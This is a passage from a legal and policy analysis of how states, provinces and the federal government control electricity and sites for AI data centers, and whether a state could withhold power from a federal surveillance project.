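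### The separate Texas grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that carries about 90 percent of the state's electricity. The grid lies entirely inside Texas and is not synchronized with the two big grids that cover the rest of the country. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission therefore treats wholesale sales within ERCOT as outside interstate commerce, and Texas regulates them.

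After 1935, Texas utilities deliberately avoided sending power across the state line so that federal rate regulation would not reach them. An ordinary connection to a grid in another state could have brought them under federal jurisdiction. In *Federal Power Commission v. Florida Power & Light* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld federal jurisdiction over a utility whose own lines never left Florida, because its power mixed with power that flowed to Georgia. ERCOT's few links to other American grids use direct current under special federal orders that leave its jurisdictional status unchanged.

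ERCOT still has to follow federal reliability standards. El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas belong to other grids, where FERC has its usual authority. Stargate Abilene, the largest AI data center in Texas, is in ERCOT.

### From application to power

A developer in Ohio asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, and PJM checks the effect on the wider grid. If the project needs new lines, they must be approved and built before the utility can supply power.

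| Step | Who decides | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | State law | Limit which companies may sell to the data center |
| Studying the effect on the grid | The utility that owns the lines, and PJM | Little, because FERC claims exclusive authority over studies for transmission service |
| Setting the price and contract | The utility, with the state commission's approval | Require deposits, long contracts or cuts during shortages |
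| Building large lines and power plants | In Ohio, the state's Power Siting Board | Refuse, delay or attach conditions |
| Switching on | The utility | Require equipment for cutting the power |

Delay can stop a project even if no one formally refuses it. In March 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. The pause lasted more than two years. In July 2025 the state commission approved new terms that require data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio then ended the pause, and requests fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, evidently because the cost of reserving power deterred the developers who were least sure they would build.

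A commission would find it harder to refuse a particular data center because of what it computes. A monopoly utility generally must serve everyone in its territory who meets its standard terms, and state laws forbid it to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers. Two data centers of the same size put the same strain on the lines even if they run different computations.

Utilities have charged some customers more because of what they compute. In 2018 a public utility in Grant County, Washington, created a higher rate for "evolving industries", which in practice meant cryptocurrency miners. The miners sued, and a federal judge upheld the rate in *Blocktree Properties v. Public Utility District No. 2 of Grant County* (2020). The utility could cite business risks, such as miners leaving when the price of bitcoin fell. Ohio, for example, would have no such business reason to charge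 more to a data center used to track protesters.

### The Energy Department's request

On October 23, 2025, the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider a federal rule for connecting large loads, generally those above 20 megawatts (docket RM26-4). FERC asked for comments on ideas such as studying flexible customers within 60 days and making large customers pay for all the grid upgrades they need.

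The department claimed that FERC already had jurisdiction over connecting large loads directly to the interstate transmission system, but FERC had historically avoided using any such power. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* reports that state regulators objected. Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* reports that former FERC chairman Mark Christie also objected, warning that federal control could raise household bills.

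FERC did less than the department wanted. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. It preliminarily defined a large load as a customer of at least 50 megawatts on a line above 69 kilovolts, and wanted studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. According to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive federal authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for large loads, the studies for that service, and the costs of the transmission upgrades it requires.

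This took little authority from the states, because utilities and grid operators already ran most of those studies. A state will find it harder to slow a project by letting a study drag on, but it can still refuse the site or set the retail terms. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* notes that the orders do not bind utilities outside the six regions. Three of the five largest data centers are outside those regions, in Tennessee, Texas and Georgia.

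FERC left the docket open, and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that if states were slow to act, "we will not hesitate" to use more of the commission's authority over transmission. FERC may also have authority it has never used. In Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*, former chairman Richard Glick reads *New York v. FERC* (2002) as allowing the commission to also assert jurisdiction over local distribution lines.

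A FERC decision in October helped the states more. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. It had asked FERC to let it cut power during shortages to large new data centers that did not bring their own supply. FERC refused, reasoning that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission also thought the plan appeared discriminatory.

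FERC was discussing shortages, and the decision gives governors no new authority. But it supports the view that any decision to single out data centers for power cuts should be left to the states.

The grid operators filed their main proposals in November. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is at least four times as long as FERC had suggested for studying a load alone.

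### What Texas built

In February 2021 a winter storm knocked out power plants across Texas. ERCOT ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to keep the grid from collapsing. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many of them for days, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 20, 2025, is partly intended to make large new customers share the cuts in future emergencies.

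The law's connection standards cover customers that want 75 megawatts or more, though the state's Public Utility Commission can lower the threshold. A customer must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether it has applied for similar service elsewhere in Texas, since developers often apply in several places and build in one. It must also tell the utility about backup generators that could supply at least half its demand, which the utility reports to ERCOT, but it doesn't have to disclose what its machines will compute.

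Opponents called the bill a "kill switch" because of its rules on disconnection. Before a new customer connects to the high-voltage grid, the utility must have procedures and equipment for cutting that customer's power, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. The law sets different rules for four situations.

| Power | Whom it covers | When it applies |
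|---|---|---|
| Mandatory cuts | Non-critical customers on high-voltage lines that connected after December 31, 2025 | ERCOT is ordering cuts to protect the grid |
| Backup generators | Large customers with enough backup | Around an energy emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all the market's remedies |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of 75 megawatts or more | Before an expected shortage, with at least 24 hours' notice |
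| Conditions on sharing a site with a power plant | Large new customers that use an existing plant's power | Whenever the commission's conditions say |

In the first two cases, ERCOT gives an order to the utility, which then acts on the customer. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* adds that the utility must try to coordinate with the customer before a mandatory cut. The governor has no role in the process but appoints the utility commissioners who oversee ERCOT.

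That chain of command can work fast. During the 2021 storm, the commission told ERCOT to set wholesale prices at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, and ERCOT did so within hours. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT is an arm of the state and immune from most lawsuits, and in 2024 it upheld the commission's orders.

Suppose the surveillance project ran in Abilene and the governor of Texas wanted to stop it. The governor could ask the commission to have ERCOT cut the power, but the cut would be legal only during a shortage and would end when the shortage did. The rule on mandatory equipment also probably doesn't cover Abilene's first buildings, because they opened in 2025.

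Even a lawful order might not stop the computing. When ERCOT invokes the rule on backup generators, the customer can either use less power or run its generators. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* is meant to protect the grid, and both options protect it equally. A data center that chose its generators could continue all its work until the diesel ran out.

The legislature could add a new ground for disconnection, such as a court's finding that a data center was illegally tracking protesters. The equipment for disconnecting it would already be in place, but cutting the power would interrupt service to every customer in the building.

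### Remote switches elsewhere

Other grids are installing similar equipment without any such law. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid from North Dakota to the Texas Panhandle, requires large new loads to have equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect them remotely. In its June orders, FERC raised the same idea for all six regional operators, with the customer paying for the equipment.

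Grid operators control these switches under federally approved rules, so a governor would have no right to use one. But their spread removes one practical objection to a state key, that someone would have to design the switch.

Cutting the power suddenly can endanger other people. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in Virginia switched to backup supplies almost simultaneously after a line fault, and grid operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage back down. The Southwest Power Pool normally limits large loads to changing their demand by 20 megawatts a minute. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would take 50 minutes to shut down, still far less time than a permit dispute takes.

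### Disconnection for other reasons

Rules for utilities usually list the grounds on which a company may disconnect a customer. Besides nonpayment, these typically include theft of power, meter tampering, fraud, dangerous wiring, interference with other customers' service, and refusing to let the utility inspect its equipment. Ohio's rules for business customers also allow disconnection when the service violates state or federal law.

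That last ground lets a utility act but does not let Ohio's governor compel it to, and it was presumably written for problems such as illegal connections. The utility would have to decide that a surveillance contract was illegal, against the advice of the federal government's lawyers, and risk a lawsuit from one of its largest customers.

Cities have sometimes cut off electricity to enforce unrelated laws. In August 2020 Los Angeles, which owns its utility, cut power to a house in the Hollywood Hills whose tenants kept holding large parties despite pandemic rules. The mayor had announced the policy in advance. Los Angeles has also authorized its utility to disconnect unlicensed cannabis shops.

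A state can probably make illegal conduct a ground for cutting off a private customer's power, but no state appears to have done this for the use of AI. A state that did would have to give the customer a fair procedure. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city utility could not disconnect customers in a billing dispute without telling them how to contest the bill. A company with a $20 billion campus would expect a full hearing before it lost power, unless the danger was immediate.

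If the customer was working for a federal agency, the contractor's immunity would probably defeat the order, just as it would defeat a licensing rule. Congress has consented to some state control by barring federal agencies, since 1987, from buying electricity in ways that violate state utility law. The provision makes an agency respect the local utility's monopoly, for example, but a court would be unlikely to read it as letting a state veto the agency's work. In *West River Electric Association v. Black Hills Power* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the provision did not apply to an air force base under exclusive federal jurisdiction.

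The federal government can also intervene in electricity supply. The Energy Department has emergency powers over electricity, and on September 1, 2026 it authorized PJM to have backup generators run as a last resort (DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026)). Congress could go further and give FERC authority over the connection of all large data centers to the grid.

### Data centers with their own power

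No utility can disconnect a data center that generates all its own electricity. If the data center also has no connection to the grid, FERC's rules on transmission and most of SB 6 do not apply to it.

State law still applies if another company owns the generators. Selling electricity to a data center next door is a retail sale, and many states allow only the local utility to make retail sales. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* warns developers that they must still comply with these state rules. Some states are relaxing the rules to attract investment. A 2025 New Hampshire law, for example, exempts off-grid electricity suppliers from most utility regulation.

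A state that gives up control over electricity may still keep some control over power plants. In Ohio, plants of 50 megawatts or more, including the gas plants that serve Meta's Prometheus campus, need approval from the state's Power Siting Board. But this approval, like zoning, comes before construction.

States have limited control over a data center's gas supply. They regulate local gas companies, but FERC regulates interstate pipelines. A data center large enough to justify its own connection to an interstate pipeline can sometimes bypass the local company. A governor who tried to cut off gas to that data center would be interfering with a federally regulated pipeline.

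Many data centers combine their own generation with the grid. Texas reviews such arrangements when a large new customer wants to take power directly from an existing plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan, and the commission has another 60 to approve it, reject it or set conditions. The commission can require the customer to cut its demand during emergencies, but the arrangement goes ahead automatically if the commission misses its deadline, according to Pillsbury. A new plant built for the data center does not go through this review.

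FERC's rules have been moving toward counting large loads even when they sit beside their own power plant. Its December 2025 order on PJM and the June 2026 follow-up limit how much of their own generation these customers can subtract when paying for the grid. This gives companies a financial reason either to rely fully on the grid or to leave it altogether.

Data centers vary widely in how much they depend on the grid. Stargate Abilene has about 360 megawatts of gas turbines on its site, less than half of what its computing hardware can use, so it could keep some work going without the grid, perhaps including the surveillance project. Microsoft has said it left out conventional backup generation for the AI chips at Fairwater Atlanta because the local grid is so reliable. Cutting the grid supply there would probably stop the chips almost at once.

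If data center operators expected states to use electricity for political leverage, more of them would build their own power plants. State control of the power supply would therefore be most effective as a check if no state had used it that way before.

### Canadian provinces

Canada's constitution gives provinces more control over electricity than US states have. Section 92A, added in 1982, lets each province make laws on developing and managing its generating facilities. Quebec and British Columbia also own their main utilities, so they can refuse to supply a customer as well as regulate it.

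Quebec changed its law in February 2023 because large customers were asking for far more power than Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, could supply. Hydro-Québec no longer has to serve a new project of 5 megawatts or more unless the minister responsible for energy approves it. The threshold in Texas is 75 megawatts. The minister considers whether the grid can handle the project and how it would affect the economy, society and the environment.

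Those grounds are much broader than reliability. A Quebec minister can openly weigh a project's value to the province, whereas an Ohio commissioner who disliked a project's purpose would need a technical excuse. But the minister's decision concerns new or additional power, so it gives the minister no general right to disconnect a data center that later takes on a surveillance contract.

A minister with this much discretion can also make expensive mistakes. In November 2023 Quebec approved 11 projects with a combined demand of 956 megawatts. One was a battery factory for the Swedish company Northvolt, which the province was also helping to finance. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025, and Quebec later gave up on the factory.

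British Columbia rations power by industry. In October 2025 the provincial government announced that AI projects would compete for 300 megawatts every two years, and other data centers for 100 megawatts. Mines, sawmills and natural gas projects do not have to compete. The whole AI allocation is less than a third of what the data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, already uses, so the province has in effect decided not to host a data center of that size on its public grid any time soon.

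In December 2022, the province had already suspended new electricity connections for cryptocurrency miners for 18 months. A timber company that wanted to move into cryptocurrency mining challenged the suspension, but the British Columbia Supreme Court upheld it in *Conifex Timber v. British Columbia* (2024). Like the Grant County case, the ruling shows that a court may let a government treat one kind of computing differently, at least when the reason is how much electricity it uses and how few jobs it creates.

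Private companies and cities own most of Alberta's electricity system, and the province has no utility like Hydro-Québec. A provincial agency, the Alberta Electric System Operator, runs the grid. In June 2025 the agency limited new loads of 75 megawatts or more to a total of 1,200 megawatts through 2028. Developers had asked for more than 16,000 megawatts. A single campus near Edmonton received 907 of the 1,200. The agency set the limit to protect the grid's reliability. Alberta wants data centers and encourages developers to build their own gas plants, which would leave the agency unable to limit them as grid customers.

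| Place | Threshold for special treatment | Who can refuse new power | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 75 megawatts | The utility commission, for some sites shared with a power plant | Mainly reliability |
| Quebec | 5 megawatts | A cabinet minister | Grid capacity, and economic, social and environmental effects |
| British Columbia | Depends on the industry | The provincial government and its utility, through a competition | Limited supply and benefit to the province |
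| Alberta | 75 megawatts | The provincial grid agency | Reliability |

### What Ottawa could override

The Canadian Parliament can take control of a local facility by declaring it to be "for the general advantage of Canada". It has done this hundreds of times, mostly for railways but also for nuclear power plants. In *Ontario Hydro v. Ontario* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed that the provinces' powers under section 92A do not prevent such a declaration. If Parliament made one for a data center or a power plant, it could regulate the facility directly, even if the province objected.

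A prime minister needs a statute for this, just as a president would need one to put data centers under FERC. But a prime minister usually leads the largest party in the House of Commons and, if that party has a majority, can expect to pass one. The main restraint is political. Parliament has hardly used the power since the 1960s because provinces resent it.

Canadian courts also protect the core of federal responsibilities, including defense, from provincial laws that seriously impair it. Quebec could probably refuse to connect a new data center whose operator hoped for military work, particularly if it treated other customers the same way. But if it cut off power to a working military data center to stop an operation, it would probably lose in court.

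The Emergencies Act of 1988 allows the federal cabinet to issue temporary orders in an emergency without waiting for new legislation, including orders directing people to provide essential services. However, if the effects of a public order emergency are confined to one province, the cabinet may not declare it unless that province's government says the situation is beyond its capacity to handle. A province can therefore already block one kind of federal emergency declaration, though not in a war or when the unrest has spread to a second province.

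## What a president can do when a state refuses

Canada's federal cabinet sometimes needs a province's agreement before it can declare an emergency. An American president can declare one without asking any governor.

Suppose Ohio has passed its law against using AI to track peaceful protesters, and a state regulator has ordered the utility to cut off the data center that runs the surveillance project. The president would probably sue first, because a state generally may not control federal work and a federal judge could lift the order within a day or two. If the judge hesitated, the president could try to move the work, restore the power, force companies to cooperate, take the building or send troops. Each step has a different legal basis, and some are far too slow to help.

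### Moving the work to federal land

President Trump's July 23, 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites for data centers and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. It relied on existing statutes, such as one that lets the military lease out land it doesn't currently need. A data center qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, protects national security, or meets other criteria. Any of four cabinet secretaries can also designate a data center as qualifying.

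The next day, the Energy Department named four sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. That October, the Air Force offered companies land on five bases. Ohio has similar federal land, including the site of the old uranium plant in the *Goodyear Atomic* case.

Trump's order replaced one that President Biden had signed in January 2025, the *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). Biden's order gave the Defense and Energy departments until the end of February to find at least three sites each. Its targets were to finish the permits by the end of 2025 and have the data centers running by the end of 2027. Even on that hopeful schedule, a president who met a refusal today would wait almost three years for new machines.

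The federal government owns some computers, but they are small by frontier standards. El Capitan, the nuclear weapons supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws about 30 megawatts, or 3 percent of the IT power at New Carlisle. It might handle a modest surveillance project, but it could not run enough AI to replace a large part of the civil service.

A private tenant on federal land may still need state environmental permits, as in *Granite Rock*, and in the West it may need a water right under state law. The president can exempt a federal agency's own source of air pollution from most requirements for a year at a time, if doing so is in the country's "paramount interest", but a commercial tenant's gas turbines would probably not qualify.

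### Emergency orders over electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and companies to connect lines or deliver electricity. The Secretary must first find that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of power or fuel, or "other causes". The law doesn't require notice or a hearing. During the Texas storm of February 2021, the department granted ERCOT's request for an order the same day.

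Energy secretaries have used this power against a state's wishes. Connecticut had blocked a new power cable under Long Island Sound from operating because parts of it were buried less deeply than its permit required. After the blackout of August 2003, the Energy Secretary ordered the cable into service, and the order stayed in force for about nine months. In 2005 the owner of a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, shut it down after the state demanded action on its pollution. The Energy Department ordered the plant back into service to protect Washington's electricity supply, but took almost four months to decide.

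The Trump administration has used section 202(c) much more freely. In May 2025 it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before a closure that state regulators had approved. It then renewed the order repeatedly, because Congress has limited each order that conflicts with environmental law to 90 days. Michigan's attorney general sued, and the plant kept running while the case went on.

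Reconnecting one data center would stretch this authority further. Cutting off a large customer leaves more electricity for everyone else in the region, so Ohio's order would not create a shortage, and the department would have to argue that "other causes" includes a threat to national defense. That argument might well fail, but the data center could have its electricity back while the judges considered it.

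### The Defense Production Act and the threat to Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad power over private industry for national defense. Title I lets the government make companies accept its orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On February 24 he gave the company until that Friday evening to agree to remove those limits. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. When the deadline passed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic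 a supply chain risk. No order under the act appears to have followed, against Anthropic or any other AI developer.

It is unclear what such an order could have achieved. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the demands the government might make:

- **Going first in the queue.** The government could get priority access to the product that everyone else buys. Agencies do this regularly, and the authority is well established.
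- **Dropping the contract's limits.** The government would say it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic would say that a model without limits is a product it has never sold, and the act does not clearly let the government demand new products. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the act's language on allocating services arguably favors the government.
- **Retraining the model.** A model retrained to remove its safeguards looks much more like a new product, and forcing a company to make one would raise free speech questions that no court has settled.

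For the surveillance project, the easiest demand, to be served before other customers, could be enough if a company is already willing to do the work. A company that objected would probably obey under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and within days ask a judge to block the demand temporarily. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court, because a credible threat could change a company's behavior.

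The act works less directly against a state, because its orders go to companies. But it protects a company that obeys an order from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so Ohio could not easily fine the data center's operator. The president could also issue an order to the utility. In January 2001 President Clinton used the act to make gas companies keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a large California utility that was running out of money. An order to the Ohio utility would conflict with the state regulator's order, but it would prevail if valid.

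In April 2020, after local health officials had closed several meatpacking plants because of COVID-19 outbreaks, President Trump signed an order invoking the Defense Production Act to keep such plants open. The Agriculture Department appears never to have issued a binding order to any plant, but most of the closed plants reopened within weeks.

Title III works more slowly because it funds projects but does not override a state's refusal to permit them. In April 2026, Trump found that the grid and its supply chains were essential to national defense. Less than three months later, New York imposed its moratorium on data centers (Sofi, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, 2026). In October, the administration put $42 million in Defense Production Act funds toward the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense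 Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). New York denied the pipeline a water permit in 2016, and its officials have opposed the project.

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone explains that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings during the lapse, though they could arguably place rated orders under old ones. An August 2026 draft stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee extended the act again. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in September and funds the government only until December 11.

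Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Their warning matters more now that Democrats are about to control both chambers.

A House committee has also voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The limit would be weak, because a national emergency that the president declares would qualify.

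### Taking the building

The federal government can take private property for public use without the state's consent if it pays the owner. The Supreme Court first upheld this power in *Kohl v. United States* (1875), when the government wanted land in Cincinnati for a post office and other federal offices. The Court reasoned that if a state could block the sale, it could stop the federal government from doing its job.

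This process, called condemnation, can be fast. Under a 1931 law, the government owns the property as soon as it files a declaration in court and deposits its estimate of the price. A judge then decides when the owner must leave. The government can also take a business temporarily. In 1942 the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and used it for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes.

The obstacle is Congress. An agency can condemn only property that Congress has authorized it to acquire, and it must have the money to pay. A $20 billion campus would surely need its own appropriation, although using one building for a few months would cost far less.

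Owning the building may not be enough if the state controls something else the project needs. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a pipeline company with federal approval could condemn land belonging to New Jersey. The company abandoned the pipeline three months later, partly because it still lacked the state's water permits.

A president who cannot wait for Congress might seize the data center by executive order. On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills when steelworkers were about to strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so.

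No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power five years earlier. In a concurrence that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wanted.

Two statutes at the time let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It complained that the procedure in the Defense Production Act, one of the two statutes, was too slow for the crisis. Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. The other statute survives. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses or fails to fill a priority order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces. It is doubtful whether computing counts as an article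 or a material, and the law would not help a civilian agency.

*Youngstown* should therefore stop a president from seizing an Ohio data center merely because the state was obstructing him. But Truman held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before he lost, and a surveillance project could finish in that time. A trial judge ruled against him after three weeks, but a higher court let him keep the mills during the appeal.

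### Federal control of the National Guard

A governor who doubted that a court order or a power cut would work might send police or the state's National Guard to block the gate. This would probably be a mistake, because the president can take command of the Guard away from the governor. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus used the Arkansas Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. On September 24 President Eisenhower put the whole Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent in Army paratroopers.

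Eisenhower relied on the laws now known as the Insurrection Act. In 2025 Trump used a narrower statute, which lets the president call up the National Guard during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". He used it in California, Oregon and Illinois in response to protests against immigration enforcement, and all three states sued.

The Supreme Court rejected his use of the statute in Illinois on December 23, 2025, by 6 to 3. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains that all six justices in the majority read "regular forces" to mean the active-duty military, not civilian police. A president can therefore call up the Guard on this ground only when he could not enforce the law even with the Army. Five of the six added that the statute probably applies only where the Army could legally enforce the law, and another statute usually forbids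 the Army from doing so. The ruling was preliminary and did not address the Insurrection Act.

The Chicago and Los Angeles cases turned out very differently. Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on October 4, 2025, according to the Supreme Court (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) reports that a judge blocked the deployment five days later and that it stayed blocked until the justices ruled.

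In Los Angeles a judge also ruled quickly, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order, and troops stayed for six months (The Washington Times (2025)). The same court held on October 23, 2026 that the call-up had probably been illegal. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomes the decision because it gives presidents only limited deference, but he notes that it had little immediate effect, since the troops had left months earlier.

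Both states had good legal arguments. Illinois kept the troops off the streets because its judge's order remained in force, while California waited sixteen months for confirmation that it was right.

In a dispute over a data center, the Insurrection Act is the greater danger to the state. One of its provisions applies when unlawful obstructions make it impracticable to enforce federal law "by the ordinary course of judicial proceedings". State troopers who defied a federal judge's order at the data center's gate would come close to meeting that condition, but a regulator defending a state order in court would not, because the courts would still be working. A governor who wants to keep federal troops away should therefore probably resist through regulatory orders and litigation, and obey the judge's rulings.

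Troops are also of limited use at a data center. They can control the entrance and escort the staff inside, but someone still has to run the machines.

### The governors' veto over Guard training

One of the two formal vetoes that states have held over federal action was the governors' veto over peacetime National Guard training, which Congress cut back in 1986 after the governors of California and Maine used it.

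At the time, the United States was supporting rebels against the government of Nicaragua, and the Pentagon was sending Guard units to train in neighboring Honduras. Several other governors objected to the missions.

The refusals caused little delay, since the Pentagon could send units from other states. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued in early 1987 after his state's troops received orders for Central America. The troops had been home for years when he lost in the Supreme Court in 1990.

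Perpich argued that the Constitution leaves the training of the militia to the states. The Court held in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) that Guard members also belong to a federal reserve force and leave the state militia while they are on federal duty. The Constitution did not require Congress to give governors a veto, so Congress could withdraw most of it.

The Court noted that a governor could still refuse a National Guard mission that would leave the state unable to deal with a local emergency. But Congress no longer let governors refuse because they disagreed with federal policy. A state that held a key to frontier compute would need the power to refuse on those grounds, and Congress withdrew that power as soon as governors used it.

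The president could not remove the veto alone, however. It remained law until Congress changed it, more than a year after the first refusal.

### Nevada's veto of Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave a state an explicit right to reject a permanent nuclear waste site. Once the president recommended a site, the state had 60 days to object. Congress then had 90 days of session to override the objection by a simple majority in each house, under rules that prevented a filibuster.

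President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the site for a national nuclear waste repository in February 2002. Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed the choice on April 8. The House voted 306 to 117 to override the veto in May, and the Senate followed in July by 60 to 39. Bush signed the resolution on July 23, 106 days after the veto.

No nuclear waste has ever gone to Yucca Mountain. The mountain is on federal land, but Nevada's state engineer refused the Energy Department a permanent supply of water. In 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the radiation standard for the site because it covered only the first 10,000 years. The department did not apply for a license until 2008. By then Harry Reid of Nevada led the Senate, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application. Congress then stopped paying for the project.

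Nevada's veto delayed the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site by less than four months. Water law, lawsuits and an unusually powerful senator delayed it further, long enough for the country to elect a president who opposed it. The federal government had promised to take the utilities' waste from 1998, and it has since paid them more than $10 billion in damages for failing to do so.

Delays in Nevada held up the whole Yucca Mountain program because Congress had told the Energy Department in 1987 to study no other site. The Honduras training is probably the better guide to compute, because a president can often use a data center in another state, just as the Pentagon could send another state's troops.

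### How much a few days are worth

A state can defeat a waste site through delay because the project takes decades. Delay may not stop a president who wants to identify protest organizers before a march, because that may require a data center for less than a week.

| Federal response | How soon it could work | What could slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| New data center on federal land | About three years | Construction, water and power |
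| Emergency electricity order | The same day, though some have taken months | A court that finds no emergency |
| Defense Production Act order | Days | A lawsuit by the company, or Congress letting the act lapse |
| Condemnation | Days or weeks, once Congress has authorized and funded it | Congress |
| Seizure without a statute | Hours | A court, perhaps after weeks |
| Calling up the Guard | About a day | A court, after days or months |

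Suppose the march is ten days away and the computing takes six. Ohio has to hold out for more than four days to make the results late. If it does, the governor has succeeded, even if a judge rules against the state the following week. But the president can shorten the job by using more chips. With twice as many, it might take three days, and Ohio would then have to hold out for more than seven.

Replacing a large part of the civil service with AI would take months or years of computing, so a two-week refusal would not stop it. But the delay would give reporters time to find out about the plan and Congress time to object.

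In either case, the most important decision is whether Ohio's order stays in force during the lawsuit. The president loses time if it does, as in Chicago, but the work continues if a judge suspends the order on the first day, as in Los Angeles. Because states may not control federal work, a judge would probably suspend the order unless Ohio could quickly show that the project was illegal, which is hard when the evidence is secret.

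Congress could settle the question in advance by copying the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. A statute could let the host state object to certain federal computing jobs, and an objection would put the job on hold unless Congress overrode it by a simple majority under fast-track rules. The stop orders in the FRONTIER Act would not do this, because they give the president's own Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model.

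Congress took 106 days to override Nevada, but it can move much faster. It authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so a president facing a real emergency could probably get a vote in less than a week. If the president wanted the vote for an illegal surveillance project, he or she would have to describe the project to members of Congress, at least in a closed session, and might prefer to drop it.

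Three days is still too long if someone is attacking hospitals, so such a statute would have to leave out cyber defense.

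## Whether a state would refuse, and whether one refusal would matter

Skeptics can accept every legal argument for a state key and still expect it to fail, because a president may not need to overrule a governor. They doubt that governors who have spent years trying to attract data centers would want to fight the president, and they doubt that one refusal would stop the surveillance project, which could move to another state.

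### Tax breaks for data centers

The Regulatory Review reports that 38 states give data centers tax incentives. The most common is a sales tax exemption on equipment, which is valuable because operators buy so much of it. Hong notes in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (2026) that some equipment lasts only three years, and that a $5 billion data center can easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery.

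Virginia and Texas have two of the largest sales tax exemptions for data centers. Operators in Virginia bought $33.2 billion of equipment and software tax-free in fiscal year 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). At the state's standard rate of 5.3 percent, the tax would have come to about $1.8 billion. Texas gave up about $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to a state forecast that The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April. A state that gives up this much revenue to attract an industry has an obvious reason to avoid driving it away.

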